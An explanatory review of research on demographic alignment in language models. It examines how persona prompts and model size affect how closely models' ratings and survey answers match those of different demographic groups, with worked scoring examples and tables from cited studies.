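# Do demographic-alignment findings from 8-billion-parameter language models hold for much larger models?

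## Demographic alignment and how it is measured

Demographic alignment is how closely a language model's answers match those of a particular group of people, such as women, over-65s or college graduates. A language model, the kind of program that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on, reads some text and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. To study alignment, researchers take a question that people have already answered, usually from an opinion poll or a rating task, and give it to the model with lettered options. People disagree on these questions and there is no right answer, so researchers compare response distributions, meaning the share of people who picked each option and the share of the model's probability that falls on it.

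"Alignment" is narrower here than in AI safety, where it usually means getting a system to do what people intend. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues introduced the measure that later studies of this kind adopted in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). They warn against treating a high score as good in itself, since a model could score well by matching a group's racist views, and no model can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion.

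Demographic alignment matters for simulated surveys and for AI raters. Polls are slow and expensive, and a model that answered as older rural women do would let a researcher pilot a questionnaire or fill in missing responses for the cost of some computing time. Researchers and companies also use models to label text as offensive or polite, work that paid annotators used to do. Annotators' ratings vary partly with their background, so an AI rater that reproduces one group's sense of what is offensive applies that group's standard to all the data it labels.

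Averages can hide errors in both uses. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, a 2024 paper, compared four models with 3,200 human participants across 16 demographic identities. It describes two failures, misportrayal and flattening. Misportrayal occurs when a model told to answer as a member of a group gives answers closer to what outsiders think of that group than to what members think of themselves. Flattening occurs when a model shows a group as more uniform than it is.

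Researchers disagree on how well language models represent people. *Missing the Margins* (Sen, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 211 papers that had appeared by December 2024. Of these, 29% concluded that models represent people, 34% that they do so partially and 32% that they do not. Some studies of the same population reached opposite conclusions despite using similar techniques.

### Personas, models and sizes

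Demographic prompting means giving a model a description of a member of some group, called a persona, and telling it to answer as that person. The wording of personas varies a good deal. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Personae?*, collected examples from 63 studies, including "I am a woman. I have 2 kids.", "Your race is Black." and rows of survey data such as "Age: 73". Santurkar and colleagues tried three formats: an instruction to pretend to be a member of a group (for example, a Democrat), a short biography, and a previous survey question with the group filled in as the answer.

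The models differ in size and in training. Size is usually measured by the number of parameters, which are the numbers a model learns in training. An "8B" model has 8 billion. A base model has learned only to predict text. Nearly all chatbots are instruction-tuned models, which are base models trained further to follow instructions and give the answers people prefer. Frontier models are the most capable ones at a given date. They are usually closed, meaning people can use them but not download them, and their developers usually don't disclose their size.

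Not all of the field works at 8B. In the review by Sen and colleagues, 80% of the papers include at least one OpenAI model and 39% include a Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models. They did not record sizes. But where researchers use downloadable models, small ones dominate. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) extracted every model used in 74,029 language-processing papers across all subjects. Among mentions of open models with a known size, 44% were in the 7–8B class, and the median size was 8B. Researchers used a 7B model in 12,198 papers, an 8B model in 8,826 and a 70B model in 4,605.

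Researchers use 8-billion-parameter models partly because their weights are open, so anyone can download the parameters, keep them, retrain them and repeat the same experiment years later. Providers can withdraw closed models, and Dong and colleagues found that a third of the papers using a closed model relied on a version that had since been shut down.

Larger models also need more hardware and computing time. At the common precision of two bytes per parameter, an 8B model takes up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on one graphics card, while a 70B model needs about 140. In the persona study *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B took about 7 hours on a single 80-gigabyte card, while the 70B version took about 40 hours on two, or about 80 card-hours.

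The last reason is technical, and it affects much of the evidence on size. With an open model, a researcher can read the answer probabilities, which are the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters as its next token, and get the whole response distribution from one pass through the model. Developers of closed frontier models mostly withhold these probabilities. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026), OpenAI has withdrawn them from its reasoning models (those that write out intermediate steps before answering), Google has switched them off for Gemini 3.x, and Anthropic has never offered them. Anyone testing such a model has to ask the same question many times and count the answers, or ask for a stated distribution, in which the model writes out a percentage for each option. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto showed in *Benchmarking Distributional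 Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) that results from these methods are not interchangeable, so comparing a small model measured one way with a frontier model measured another does not isolate the effect of size.

### Three questions about size

The question of whether findings from small models hold for large ones can mean at least three things, and researchers often answer one while seeming to answer another.

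The simplest measure is overall match, which is how closely a model's answers match people's, averaged over all the groups. Do larger models match better? Default alignment describes which groups a model's answers match best when the prompt names no group. If small models match college graduates best, do large ones as well? The steering effect is the change in a model's match with a group when the prompt names that group. Does a persona bring a large model closer to the people it describes, and does it do so more reliably than with a small model?

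A larger model can match people better overall without matching different groups more evenly or adopting personas more accurately. Suppose a small model scores 0.70 with graduates and 0.60 with people who left school early, and a large model scores 0.80 and 0.70. The overall match has improved by 0.10, but default alignment is still 0.10 higher for graduates. The scores don't measure how well either model adopts a persona, since neither was given one. The claim that "bigger models represent people better" would therefore be supported only for the overall match.

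### The matching score

The main measure suits questions with ordered options, such as a scale from "not offensive at all" to "very offensive". It is based on the earth mover's distance (EMD), which is the least work needed to turn the model's distribution of answers into the people's. The work of moving probability from one option to another is the amount moved times the number of steps between them.

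For K ordered options there is a short way to compute it. Add up each distribution from the first option onwards, so that P₁ is the model's share on the first option, P₂ its share on the first two together, and so on, with Q₁, Q₂ and the rest for people. Then

EMD = |P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + … + |Pₖ₋₁ − Qₖ₋₁|, with k = K.

The last running total is always 1 for both, so it drops out. The largest possible value is K − 1, which occurs when all the people are at one end of the scale and all the model's probability is at the other. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives a score between 0 and 1, where 1 is a perfect match:

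s = 1 − EMD / (K − 1)

The steering effect is the difference between two such scores against the same group's answers:

steering effect = s with the persona − s without it

A positive value means the persona moved the model towards the group, and a negative value means away from it. Santurkar and colleagues averaged s over 1,498 questions from American opinion polls and compared against 60 demographic groups. They excluded refusals to answer from the score and counted them separately, because "refused" has no position on an ordered scale.

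An example from *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026), a study of AI raters, illustrates the score. Four men and four women rated how offensive they found an angry Reddit comment about laws on what women may do with their bodies, from A (not offensive at all) to E (very offensive). Two men chose B and two chose C. Among the women, two chose A, one chose C and one chose E. The 70-billion-parameter Llama rated the same comment with no persona, with a male persona and with a female persona. In the mean ratings below, A to E count as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The bottom row shows an imaginary rater that gives every option equal probability.

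| | A | B | C | D | E | Mean rating | s with men | s with women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | .50 | .50 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Women | .50 | 0 | .25 | 0 | .25 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Llama 70B, no persona | .00 | .07 | .40 | .52 | .01 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Llama 70B as a man | .12 | .46 | .28 | .13 | .01 | 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Llama 70B as a woman | .84 | .13 | .02 | .01 | .00 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
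| Even spread | .20 | .20 | .20 | .20 | .20 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

The men's running totals over the first four options are 0, 0.50, 1 and 1. Without a persona, the model's are 0, 0.07, 0.47 and 0.99. The gaps are 0, 0.43, 0.53 and 0.01, which sum to 0.97, so s is 1 minus a quarter of that, or about 0.76. With the man persona, the gaps are 0.12, 0.08, 0.14 and 0.01, and s rises to 0.91, a steering effect of a little over 0.15. For the women, the same arithmetic gives about 0.64 without a persona and 0.67 with one, an effect of just under 0.04 before rounding.

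By this measure, both personas helped. But the woman persona overshot. It moved 84% of the probability to "not offensive at all", an answer only half the women gave, and gave no probability to "very offensive", which one woman chose. The man persona fits the women better (0.80) than the woman persona does. A positive steering effect shows that the model ended up nearer the group than it began, but not that it took the group's point of view.

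Comparing only mean ratings would have hidden most of this. Men and women have the same mean, 0.375, but the men agreed that the comment was mildly offensive while the women split, and the two groups' ratings match at only 0.75. Comparing means would also reverse the result for the woman persona, because the model's average moves from 0.24 to 0.33 away from the women's. *Population Fidelity* (2026) describes the same problem in earlier, larger-scale survey work, which found that models can come close to a population's average answers and still miss much of the variation within it.

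A distribution from only four raters is noisy, though. Each woman accounts for a quarter of the group's distribution, so if one of them changes her answer by a single step, s can change by about 0.06, more than the whole steering effect. If the woman who chose C had chosen D, the model's score with women would have been 0.70 without the persona and 0.61 with it, flipping the effect to about −0.09. No single text can support a conclusion about personas, so studies average over thousands of texts.

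Averaging does less to correct another weakness, which is that hedged predictions tend to score well against divided groups whether or not the model has learned anything about them. As the table's bottom row shows, spreading probability evenly across the options would score 0.85 with the women, well above any of the Llama's three attempts. This matters when comparing base models, which usually spread their probability widely, with instruction-tuned ones, which tend to concentrate it on one or two options. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore check their results against mode accuracy, which gives credit only when the model's most probable option is also the one people chose most often.

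### Other measures

Several studies of model size use different measures. Total variation distance is the share of probability that would have to move between options to make two distributions equal. It is calculated as half the sum of the absolute differences across options. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average, over people's answers, of the logarithm of a ratio: the share of people who gave the answer divided by the model's probability for it. It grows without limit as the model's probability for an answer that people gave approaches zero. Wasserstein distance is the general name for the least work needed to turn one distribution into another. Its basic form, with ordered options one step apart, is the EMD. Cohen's kappa measures how often two raters give the same label beyond what chance would produce, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It is usually lower than raw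 agreement. When Dong and colleagues had two models extract the same information from papers, the models agreed 96.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.93.

The choice of measure matters most when the options have an order. Santurkar and colleagues imagine a question on which everyone answers "a great deal". One model puts all its probability on "a fair amount", another on "not at all". Total variation and KL divergence treat the two as equally wrong, while on a four-point scale s gives 0.67 to the first and 0 to the second. When the options have no order, such as which party someone voted for, there are no steps to count, so total variation is the better choice. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, also divide their measures by whether the options have an order.

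Different measures can give very different results, as the Reddit comment shows. The woman persona reduces the total variation distance between the model and the women from 0.74 to 0.48, a large improvement. Measured by s, the improvement is small, and measured by mean ratings, the persona makes alignment worse. A difference between a study of a small model and a study of a large one may therefore come from the measure rather than the models.

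All of these measures assess one question or one text at a time, so they miss how people's opinions on different issues are related. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, give the example of a model that matches the level of support for each of two policies but fails to reflect that real people who support one tend to oppose the other.

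## Findings from models of 3 to 12 billion parameters

Studies of demographic prompting have usually tested one or two attributes at a time, or compared no persona with a single full one. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) used five rating tasks and tested every combination of the attributes recorded for each task's human raters. They ran these tests on five open instruction-tuned models (Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Gemma3-12B).

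The toxicity data come from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan and include eight attributes of each rater, which makes 255 possible combinations. The sentiment data consist of sentences about old and young people and include nine attributes of each rater. All of these raters were 50 or older. The politeness and offensiveness data have five attributes each. In the emotion task, the model reads a description of an event and picks one of seven emotions. The data for this task have seven attributes, including the parents' occupations.

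In prompts without a persona, the researchers asked the model to rate the text. In prompts with one, they asked how "a person of" the listed attributes would rate it. They averaged over three wordings and shuffled the answer options. They scored the models by a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which compares the model's label with one rater's label at a time and penalises a miss by the square of its distance. On a five-point scale, a miss of one step is penalised a sixteenth as much as a miss of four. For emotions, which have no order, they used plain accuracy.

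Each cell below gives the scores without a persona, with the best persona (and its number of attributes), and with every attribute. A dash means no persona improved the score.

| Task | Llama 3B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 7B | DeepSeek 7B | Gemma 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | .275 / .299 (2) / .258 | .276 / .323 (2) / .271 | .157 / .294 (3) / .240 | .100 / – / .072 | .230 / .271 (1) / .231 |
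| Sentiment | .347 / .350 (1) / .281 | .419 / – / .401 | .337 / .357 (2) / .267 | .265 / .291 (5) / .227 | .388 / – / .305 |
| Politeness | .349 / – / .239 | .448 / – / .365 | .435 / – / .375 | .244 / – / .119 | .372 / .411 (1) / .393 |
| Offensiveness | .186 / – / .117 | .243 / .246 (3) / .223 | .205 / .256 (1) / .205 | .101 / – / .087 | .248 / – / .175 |
| Emotion (accuracy) | .560 / .572 (4) / .554 | .483 / .611 (1) / .601 | .603 / .641 (1) / .623 | .357 / – / .301 | .726 / – / .626 |

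Personas helped the most models on toxicity, where four of the five improved. Adding the rater's LGBTQ status and political affiliation raised Mistral's kappa from 0.276 to 0.323, and a three-attribute persona raised Qwen's from 0.157 to 0.294. On politeness, four of the five models did best without a persona, and adding race alone lowered Llama's kappa from 0.349 to 0.252.

Which attributes helped also varied by model. Race raised Gemma's kappa on politeness and lowered every other model's. On offensiveness, it raised Qwen's kappa from 0.205 to 0.256 and lowered Gemma's from 0.248 to 0.167. Age raised Mistral's accuracy on emotion by 12.9 percentage points and lowered Gemma's by 3.9.

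### Is it the number of attributes?

In 12 of the 25 pairings of model and task that Kamruzzaman and colleagues tested, the model did best with no persona. In 11 of the other 13, the best persona had one to three attributes. The full set of attributes never did best. These results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that agreement peaks at one to three attributes and falls with the full set.

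The comparison is biased against the full set, though. Eight attributes give 92 personas of one to three attributes but only one with all eight, and the best of 92 scores will tend to beat a single score even if the number of attributes makes no difference. Comparing the full set with no persona is fairer. On the four tasks scored by kappa, the full set was significantly worse than no persona in 12 of 20 pairings and significantly better in two. The paper's text describes significant harm for most models on toxicity, but the detailed results show significant harm only for DeepSeek and a significant gain for Qwen.

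Which attributes the persona contains seems to matter more than how many. Gemma's accuracy on emotion fell from 0.726 to 0.418 when the persona gave only the person's field of study, and to 0.474 when it gave only their country. With all seven attributes it was 0.626, higher than with five of the seven when each was given alone.

A good part of the gains and losses from persona prompts could come from the form of the question rather than from the attributes. On politeness, naming any single attribute lowered Llama's kappa to between 0.237 and 0.282. On emotion, every single attribute, including the father's occupation, raised Mistral's accuracy by at least 7.9 points. The persona prompts ask the model to predict someone else's rating instead of rating the text, and the study has no control prompt that asks about "a person" with no attributes.

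### Why gains look small person by person

Results also depend on the scoring. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats a rating as the sum of three parts: how people in general see the text, how the rater's group differs from that, and a remainder specific to the rater. A persona can help a model predict the second part but not the third, which is much larger. In three datasets, no single attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people labelled the same text. In POPQUORN, the source of Kamruzzaman and colleagues' politeness and offensiveness data, the maximum was 2.6%.

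Averaging over raters shrinks the part of their ratings that is personal rather than shared by their group. Its variance falls from σ² for one rater to σ²/n for the average of n raters, while the real difference between groups stays the same size. Wang and colleagues saw this effect when they prompted nine models with and without the rater's demographics. When the models also had to reason about how the rater's group would read the text, accuracy on individual raters rose only from 0.587 to 0.588, but the correlation with groups' average judgements rose from 0.269 to 0.301, and with the whole population's from 0.434 to 0.543. They also trained models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on people's ratings and found much the same contrast.

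A flat kappa is therefore weak evidence that a small model has learned nothing about a group. Kamruzzaman and colleagues also pool all the raters, and 72% of the raters in the toxicity data are White. A persona that improved agreement with Black raters but reduced it with White raters could therefore appear as an overall loss.

### When does an attribute help?

Kamruzzaman and colleagues looked for an explanation in the human labels. They first measured each attribute's influence, meaning how much it contributes when a simple statistical model predicts labels from demographics alone. Influence did not reliably predict which attributes helped a language model. None of the 25 correlations was significant, and they ranged from −0.60 to 0.57.

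They then measured how learnable each attribute was, using the kappa of a text classifier that could weight each word differently for each group, so that "threat" might count for more when the rater was a woman. On toxicity, the more learnable attributes tended to work better for Qwen (a correlation of 0.71). On offensiveness, the relationship was reversed, with a correlation of −0.7 or below for four of the five models. Age was the most learnable attribute there, yet it cut Gemma's kappa from 0.248 to 0.152. But the offensiveness correlation rests on five attributes whose learnability scores all fall between 0.297 and 0.316, so a small change in the data could reorder them.

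To explain the reversal, the paper also considers coherence, which is whether the groups within an attribute react similarly to the same words. It measures this by correlating the groups' weights for the 200 most influential words for each attribute. Race (0.25) and LGBTQ status (0.21) were coherent on toxicity, and both appear in successful personas. Gender scored −0.63 on sentiment, so words that pushed women's ratings one way tended to push men's the other. The paper argues that an attribute helps when its signal is both learnable and coherent, because no single persona can satisfy groups that react in opposite ways.

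I don't think that last step follows.

A persona prompt names only the rater's own group. Knowing the rater's gender should be more useful if men and women react to words in opposite ways, and should add little if they react alike. Incoherence may mark the differences that small models have failed to learn, but it doesn't prevent a model from acting on them. Gemma's results also include counterexamples. The importance of religion had a coherence of about zero on toxicity, yet it was Gemma's best attribute there. On emotion, country was both the most learnable and the most coherent attribute, but it lowered Gemma's accuracy by 25 points.

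### Activity inside the models

The same study also examined neurons, the individual computing units in a model. For each text, the researchers identified the ten most active neurons in every layer as the model wrote its answer, both with and without a persona. They then calculated what share of the neurons identified with a persona were not identified without one. If that share reflects knowledge about the group, attributes with a higher share should also produce better agreement.

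On toxicity, the correlations were positive for Llama (0.74) and Qwen (0.77). Elsewhere the correlation was often negative, reaching −0.98 for Gemma on emotion. DeepSeek had by far the most persona-specific activity, with 70% to 80% of its active neurons new on toxicity, compared with 36% to 49% for the other models. It was also the least steerable. Kamruzzaman and colleagues write that DeepSeek scored best without a persona on every task, but their results include one significant gain, from a five-attribute persona on sentiment.

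DeepSeek-R1-7B is an unusual model to draw conclusions from because its developers trained it on reasoning written by a much larger model. Kamruzzaman and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain the result. The neuron counts are also only correlational evidence, since nobody switched the neurons on or off to see whether the answers changed.

In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) intervened on the base version of Mistral-7B, using American opinion polls. Robbani measured how differently 169 groups, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29, answer the polls, and how differently the model represents those groups internally. The two patterns correlated at about 0.6 for some kinds of group and matched least well for groups defined by race and religion. Yet replacing the whole identity in the prompt moved the model's answers by less than 2% of their error, and by 3.9% in an instruction-tuned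 Mistral. On one question, two age groups differed by 11 points in the polls but by only 1.7 in the model's answers.

So a 7B model can have a fairly accurate representation of how groups differ and hardly use it. A larger model might use its representation better, or might have a more accurate one and still not use it. Robbani found a similar representation in Qwen3-8B but ran the interventions only on Mistral.

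### The Ghost Annotator

These findings do not show which demographic groups small models resemble when the prompt doesn't specify one. Earlier work had found default leanings in large closed models too. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) reports that GPT-4o and Claude matched raters' views of offensiveness less well the older the rater was. Kamruzzaman and colleagues cite another study in which models matched White raters best on politeness and offensiveness.

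In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) had four instruction-tuned models (Llama at 1B and 8B, and Qwen at 1.5B and 7B) rate posts and comments from four datasets on violence, hate speech, offensiveness and unacceptability. For each human label, they calculated a score for how far the model's answer probabilities were from that label. The score is zero if the model puts all its probability on the person's label and highest if the model is confident of a different one.

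They summarised each annotator by the three quartiles of these scores. They summarised the model the same way, but used only its "ghost predictions", the cases where its label matched none of the human labels. This summary is the Ghost Annotator. They then ranked the annotators by how similar their quartiles were to the Ghost Annotator's, and counted how many members of each group fell in the closest quarter of annotators. A group with no special resemblance to the model should have about 25% of its members there.

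Only the offensiveness dataset had enough annotators from different backgrounds, so all the group results rely on it. With the Ghost Annotator built from any of the other three datasets, the closest group was always women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania, at 28% to 29%, and the farthest was men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa, at 21% to 22%. The figures hardly changed between models. Lai and colleagues infer that the cause is structural and probably lies in the text all such models are trained on, which would imply that larger models share it.

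The evidence that the groups differ is thin. With 169 men in the Sub-Saharan group and 133 women in the Oceanian one, the standard errors around the neutral value of 25% are about 3.3 and 3.8 points. Both groups are roughly one standard error from neutral, and they are the extremes of ten groups. If no group differed from any other, chance alone would usually produce wider extremes. Lai and colleagues did find that the similarity scores differ from random ones, but that comparison doesn't test whether one group differs from another.

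The agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it appears. The method reduces each model to three numbers and compares only their proportions, so models that behave quite differently can get nearly identical results. The method measures resemblance in the cases where the model agreed with no one, which is quite different from what default alignment usually means.

When the Ghost Annotator and the human annotators came from the same dataset, the results no longer agreed across models. The share of Sub-Saharan men in the closest quarter rose from 13% for Llama 1B to 27% for Llama 8B, but fell from 24% for Qwen 1.5B to 18% for Qwen 7B. The share of Oceanian women stayed above 25% in all four models, so that half of the pattern is more consistent.

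### What an eightfold range can show

Even if the pattern had been solid, the eightfold range from Llama 1B to Llama 8B, though wide enough to reveal a steep trend, could easily miss a shallow one that matters at larger sizes. A 70B model is nearly nine times the size of Llama 8B, and a 405B model is about fifty times its size. If the Sub-Saharan group's shortfall of 3.5 points shrank by 2 points with every tenfold increase in size, it would change by only 1.8 points between 1B and 8B, about half the standard error, and would be gone before 60B.

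Two sizes per family are also too few to show whether a change continues as models get larger. Wang and colleagues tested a wider range of sizes. The table gives the correlation between their models' predictions and groups' average judgements of offensiveness, both without demographics and with demographics plus reasoning about them.

| Model | Without | With | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | .247 | .227 | −.020 |
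| Llama 8B | .210 | .277 | +.067 |
| Llama 70B | .296 | .330 | +.034 |
| Qwen 4B | .282 | .262 | −.020 |
| Qwen 9B | .229 | .326 | +.097 |
| Qwen 27B | .317 | .347 | +.030 |
| Qwen 122B | .291 | .325 | +.034 |

Demographic personas hurt the smallest model in each family and helped all the larger ones, with the greatest gains at 8B and 9B. A study that tested nothing larger would have found a steep rise with size. Extending the line from Llama 3B through 8B predicts a gain of about 0.26 at 70B, but the actual gain was 0.034. The exact figures deserve little weight because these are single runs of models from slightly different releases, and only the 122B Qwen was allowed to reason at length before answering. The results do show that the direction of a persona's effect can change between 3B and 12B, and that the trend in this range is a poor predictor of the effect in larger models.

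Even a stable pattern from 1B to 8B would not show what caused it, because all four of Lai and colleagues' models had been through instruction tuning, which could produce a shared leaning as easily as the original training text could. Their study also found that the larger models were more confident than the smaller ones when their label matched no human's. Lai and colleagues and Kamruzzaman and colleagues both list the absence of closed models as a limitation, and Kamruzzaman and colleagues add that their findings may not hold for larger models.

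### Patterns to check in larger models

- Size is a poor predictor of overall match across model families. The 3B Llama agreed with raters on toxicity better than the 12B Gemma did. A steady rise within families would show that differences between developers had hidden the effect of size.
- Without a persona, models match White raters best, at least in the earlier work on politeness and offensiveness. Larger models would overturn this if the gaps between groups narrowed.
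- Personas are unreliable. In nearly half of Kamruzzaman and colleagues' pairings, no persona beat leaving it out.
- The attributes that help one model often hurt another. If large models agreed on which ones help, the disagreement would look like a weakness of small models rather than a property of the human data.
- Long personas rarely beat the best short ones.
- Models respond to having a persona more than to which persona it is. A large model that used what it knows about groups would give answers that differ between personas about as much as real groups differ.

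## Judgements of text by models of 4 to 70 billion parameters

Occhipinti and colleagues tested several of these patterns in larger models. They used 23 open models from five families: Gemma 3 (4B, 12B and 27B), Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), Ministral 3 (8B and 14B), OLMo 3 (7B and 32B) and Qwen 3 (8B, 14B and 32B). They ran base and instruction-tuned versions of every size except Qwen 3 32B, which has only an instruction-tuned version. Comparing sizes within a family removes many of the differences between developers that complicate the small-model results, and comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version isolates the effect of instruction tuning.

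The human ratings come from DEMO, the dataset behind *Beyond Demographics* (2025). People rated 3,718 workplace emails for politeness, 1,500 Reddit comments for offensiveness and 1,992 tweets for intimacy, all on five-point scales. The emails and comments are from POPQUORN. Occhipinti and colleagues report 43,402 judgements by 971 annotators, although their figures for the three tasks add up to 47,740. The lower total works out to about six ratings per text, and often only one of them is from a Black or an Asian annotator.

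The researchers dropped groups with too few annotators, including Hispanic and non-binary people, which left 16 groups: two genders, eight age brackets, three races and three levels of education. Each persona named one or two of these attributes in a line before the question, such as "you are 35 to 39 years old". The researchers used s to score the model's answer probabilities against group members' ratings of the same text, making 268,000 comparisons per model. They weighted every group equally in the averages so that the many White annotators wouldn't dominate them.

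### Overall match

Larger models matched people better. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, s had a correlation of 0.85 with the logarithm of the parameter count. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.96, so the correlation is fairly certain to be positive, but its strength is uncertain. Kamruzzaman and colleagues found no such trend among models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. The wider range of sizes here is probably one reason for the difference. Another is that Occhipinti and colleagues score models against a group's whole distribution of ratings, which averages out some of the variation between raters.

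Occhipinti and colleagues report a correlation but no slope, so their result doesn't show how much s rises when a model is ten times larger. They also don't repeat the correlation with mode accuracy in place of s, so some of the rise could come from larger models hedging in a way that raises s.

Instruction tuning also raised scores, by 0.077 over the base models when no persona was used, which is equivalent to moving about 31% of the probability one step closer to people's answers. Hedging can't explain this gain, because the base models hedged far more. Entropy, which measures how evenly probability is spread across the answers, was 92% of its maximum for the base models and 27% for the instruction-tuned models.

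### Default alignment

Occhipinti and colleagues found that, averaged over the three tasks, models without a persona matched White and college-educated annotators best. The gap between White and Black annotators was 0.089 in base models and 0.047 in instruction-tuned ones. The gap between men and women was less than 0.01. Base models were generally closest to the oldest annotators, while most instruction-tuned models were closest to the youngest.

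Part of the race gap comes from the number of raters. If only one Black annotator rated a text, the group's distribution puts all its weight on one rating. A model that spreads its probability evenly scores between 0.50 and 0.70 against any single rating, but it scored 0.85 against the four women in the Reddit example. Most texts have ratings from several White annotators, so such a model would seem closer to them even if every group held the same opinions.

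To remove this advantage, Occhipinti and colleagues kept one random rating per group for each text, recalculated the gaps, and averaged over 20 such draws. Most of the gap in base models disappeared, and in a few it reversed. The race gap in instruction-tuned models shrank but remained in all of them. Mode accuracy, which ignores how widely a model spreads its probability, showed the same difference between base and instruction-tuned models. So instruction-tuned models do default towards White annotators, though the size of the effect is uncertain, while in base models the effect is mostly an artefact.

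The group that models match best by default also varies by task. All 12 instruction-tuned models matched White annotators better than Black annotators on politeness and intimacy, but only nine did on offensiveness, where the average gap was 0.023. On politeness, Asian annotators were the closest racial group for half of the models. The results for education varied even more by task. All 12 models were closest to college graduates on politeness, but nine were closest to people with a high-school education or less on offensiveness.

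### Who gains and who loses from a persona

Personas improved the match in 10 of the 11 base models, with an average gain of 0.014 across all 11. Of the 12 instruction-tuned models, five improved, two stayed the same and five got worse. Model size made no visible difference to the steering effect, which had a correlation of 0.016 with the logarithm of the parameter count across all 23 models.

The 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.40 to 0.43, which rules out a strong trend but not a moderate one. The correlation also pools base and instruction-tuned models, which respond to personas differently, so it could hide a trend within either type. Because it averages each model's results over all groups, larger models could help White annotators more and harm Black annotators more without changing the correlation.

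The averages hide large differences between groups. In base models, naming the group improved the match for every group. In instruction-tuned models, it improved the match for White annotators, men, college graduates and people with a high-school education or less, but worsened it for Black and Asian annotators, women and people with graduate degrees. The match fell most for Black annotators, by 0.033 (95% interval 0.020 to 0.048). Occhipinti and colleagues describe this pattern as a gain for majority groups and a loss for minorities, which fits the results for race better than those for education.

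Most of the harm was in judgements of offensiveness, where the Black persona lowered the match with Black annotators by 0.074 and the persona of a Black woman lowered the match with Black women by 0.087, the largest loss in the study. On intimacy, the match with Black annotators fell by 0.018. On politeness, the match did not fall for any minority group.

Several checks suggest that the harm is not an artifact of the scoring. Under mode accuracy, the effect had the same direction for 14 of the 16 groups. Refusals don't explain the harm either, because the five answer letters took at least 99.7% of the next-token probability in every instruction-tuned model. On offensiveness, adding a persona changed the letters' total share by less than 0.0001.

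In instruction-tuned models, the gains from a persona depend more on the prompt's wording than the losses do. In an alternative prompt, the model stated its own demographics in a short interview before it rated the text. This lowered the steering effect in these models by 0.020 on average and made it negative for all 16 groups, including White annotators and men. The effect for Black annotators, already negative, went from −0.027 to −0.035. The change of wording hardly affected base models, in which every group still gained.

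### Stereotype or starting point?

Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that a model given a persona expresses an expectation about the group instead of the group's own view. Using ratings from 0 to 1, they compared how far a group's average rating lies from everyone's average with how far the persona moved the model's average rating. The two numbers would be equal if the persona represented the group faithfully.

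| Group | Offensiveness: people | Base models | Instruction-tuned | Politeness: people | Base models | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −.018 | −.070 | −.026 | −.001 | +.054 | +.051 |
| Black | +.052 | +.005 | +.080 | +.028 | +.022 | +.003 |
| Asian | −.003 | −.031 | +.010 | −.027 | +.047 | +.029 |
| Men | +.006 | −.044 | −.004 | +.005 | +.027 | +.020 |
| Women | +.003 | −.026 | +.039 | +.001 | +.029 | +.009 |

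Gender offers the clearest support for their conclusion. Women found the comments about as offensive as everyone else did, but the woman persona raised the instruction-tuned models' ratings by 0.039. Asian annotators gave lower politeness ratings than average, but the Asian persona raised the models' ratings. The Black persona moved offensiveness ratings in the right direction, but by 0.080, about 1.5 times the real difference of 0.052.

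Occhipinti and colleagues describe the shifts in ratings as largely insensitive to real differences between groups, with offensiveness ratings rising whatever the group, but their own results don't support this. The White persona lowered the instruction-tuned models' offensiveness ratings, in line with the real difference. Across the 11 personas for gender, race and the two combined, the shifts in instruction-tuned models correlate with the real differences at about 0.8 on offensiveness, 0.7 on intimacy and −0.4 on politeness. These figures are rough because the personas overlap, but they suggest that the models contain some information about which groups are more easily offended.

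The Black persona seems to reduce the match so much mainly because of the model's starting point. Suppose a model without a persona rates comments 0.10 above the average person. Black annotators rate them 0.052 above, so the model is already 0.048 too high for them. A persona that reproduced this group difference exactly would add 0.052, leaving the model 0.100 too high and making the match worse.

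The results look much like this. The Black persona raised average ratings by 0.080 and lowered s by 0.074, a nearly equal amount, as expected when a model's ratings are already too high and rise further. By the same arithmetic, a faithful shift would have lowered s by about 0.05, so exaggeration accounts for only about a third of the loss. Starting points don't fully explain the Asian persona's result on offensiveness, where s fell by 0.035 but the average rating shifted by only 0.010. That persona must also have changed ratings in ways that cancel out in the average.

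Occhipinti and colleagues recognise that the effect of raising a model's ratings depends on where they started. For offensiveness, the more a persona raised a model's ratings, the less they matched human ratings (a correlation of −0.93). For politeness, the correlation was positive (0.75) because the models had started too low, at 0.38 against a human average of 0.58, so almost any increase improved the match.

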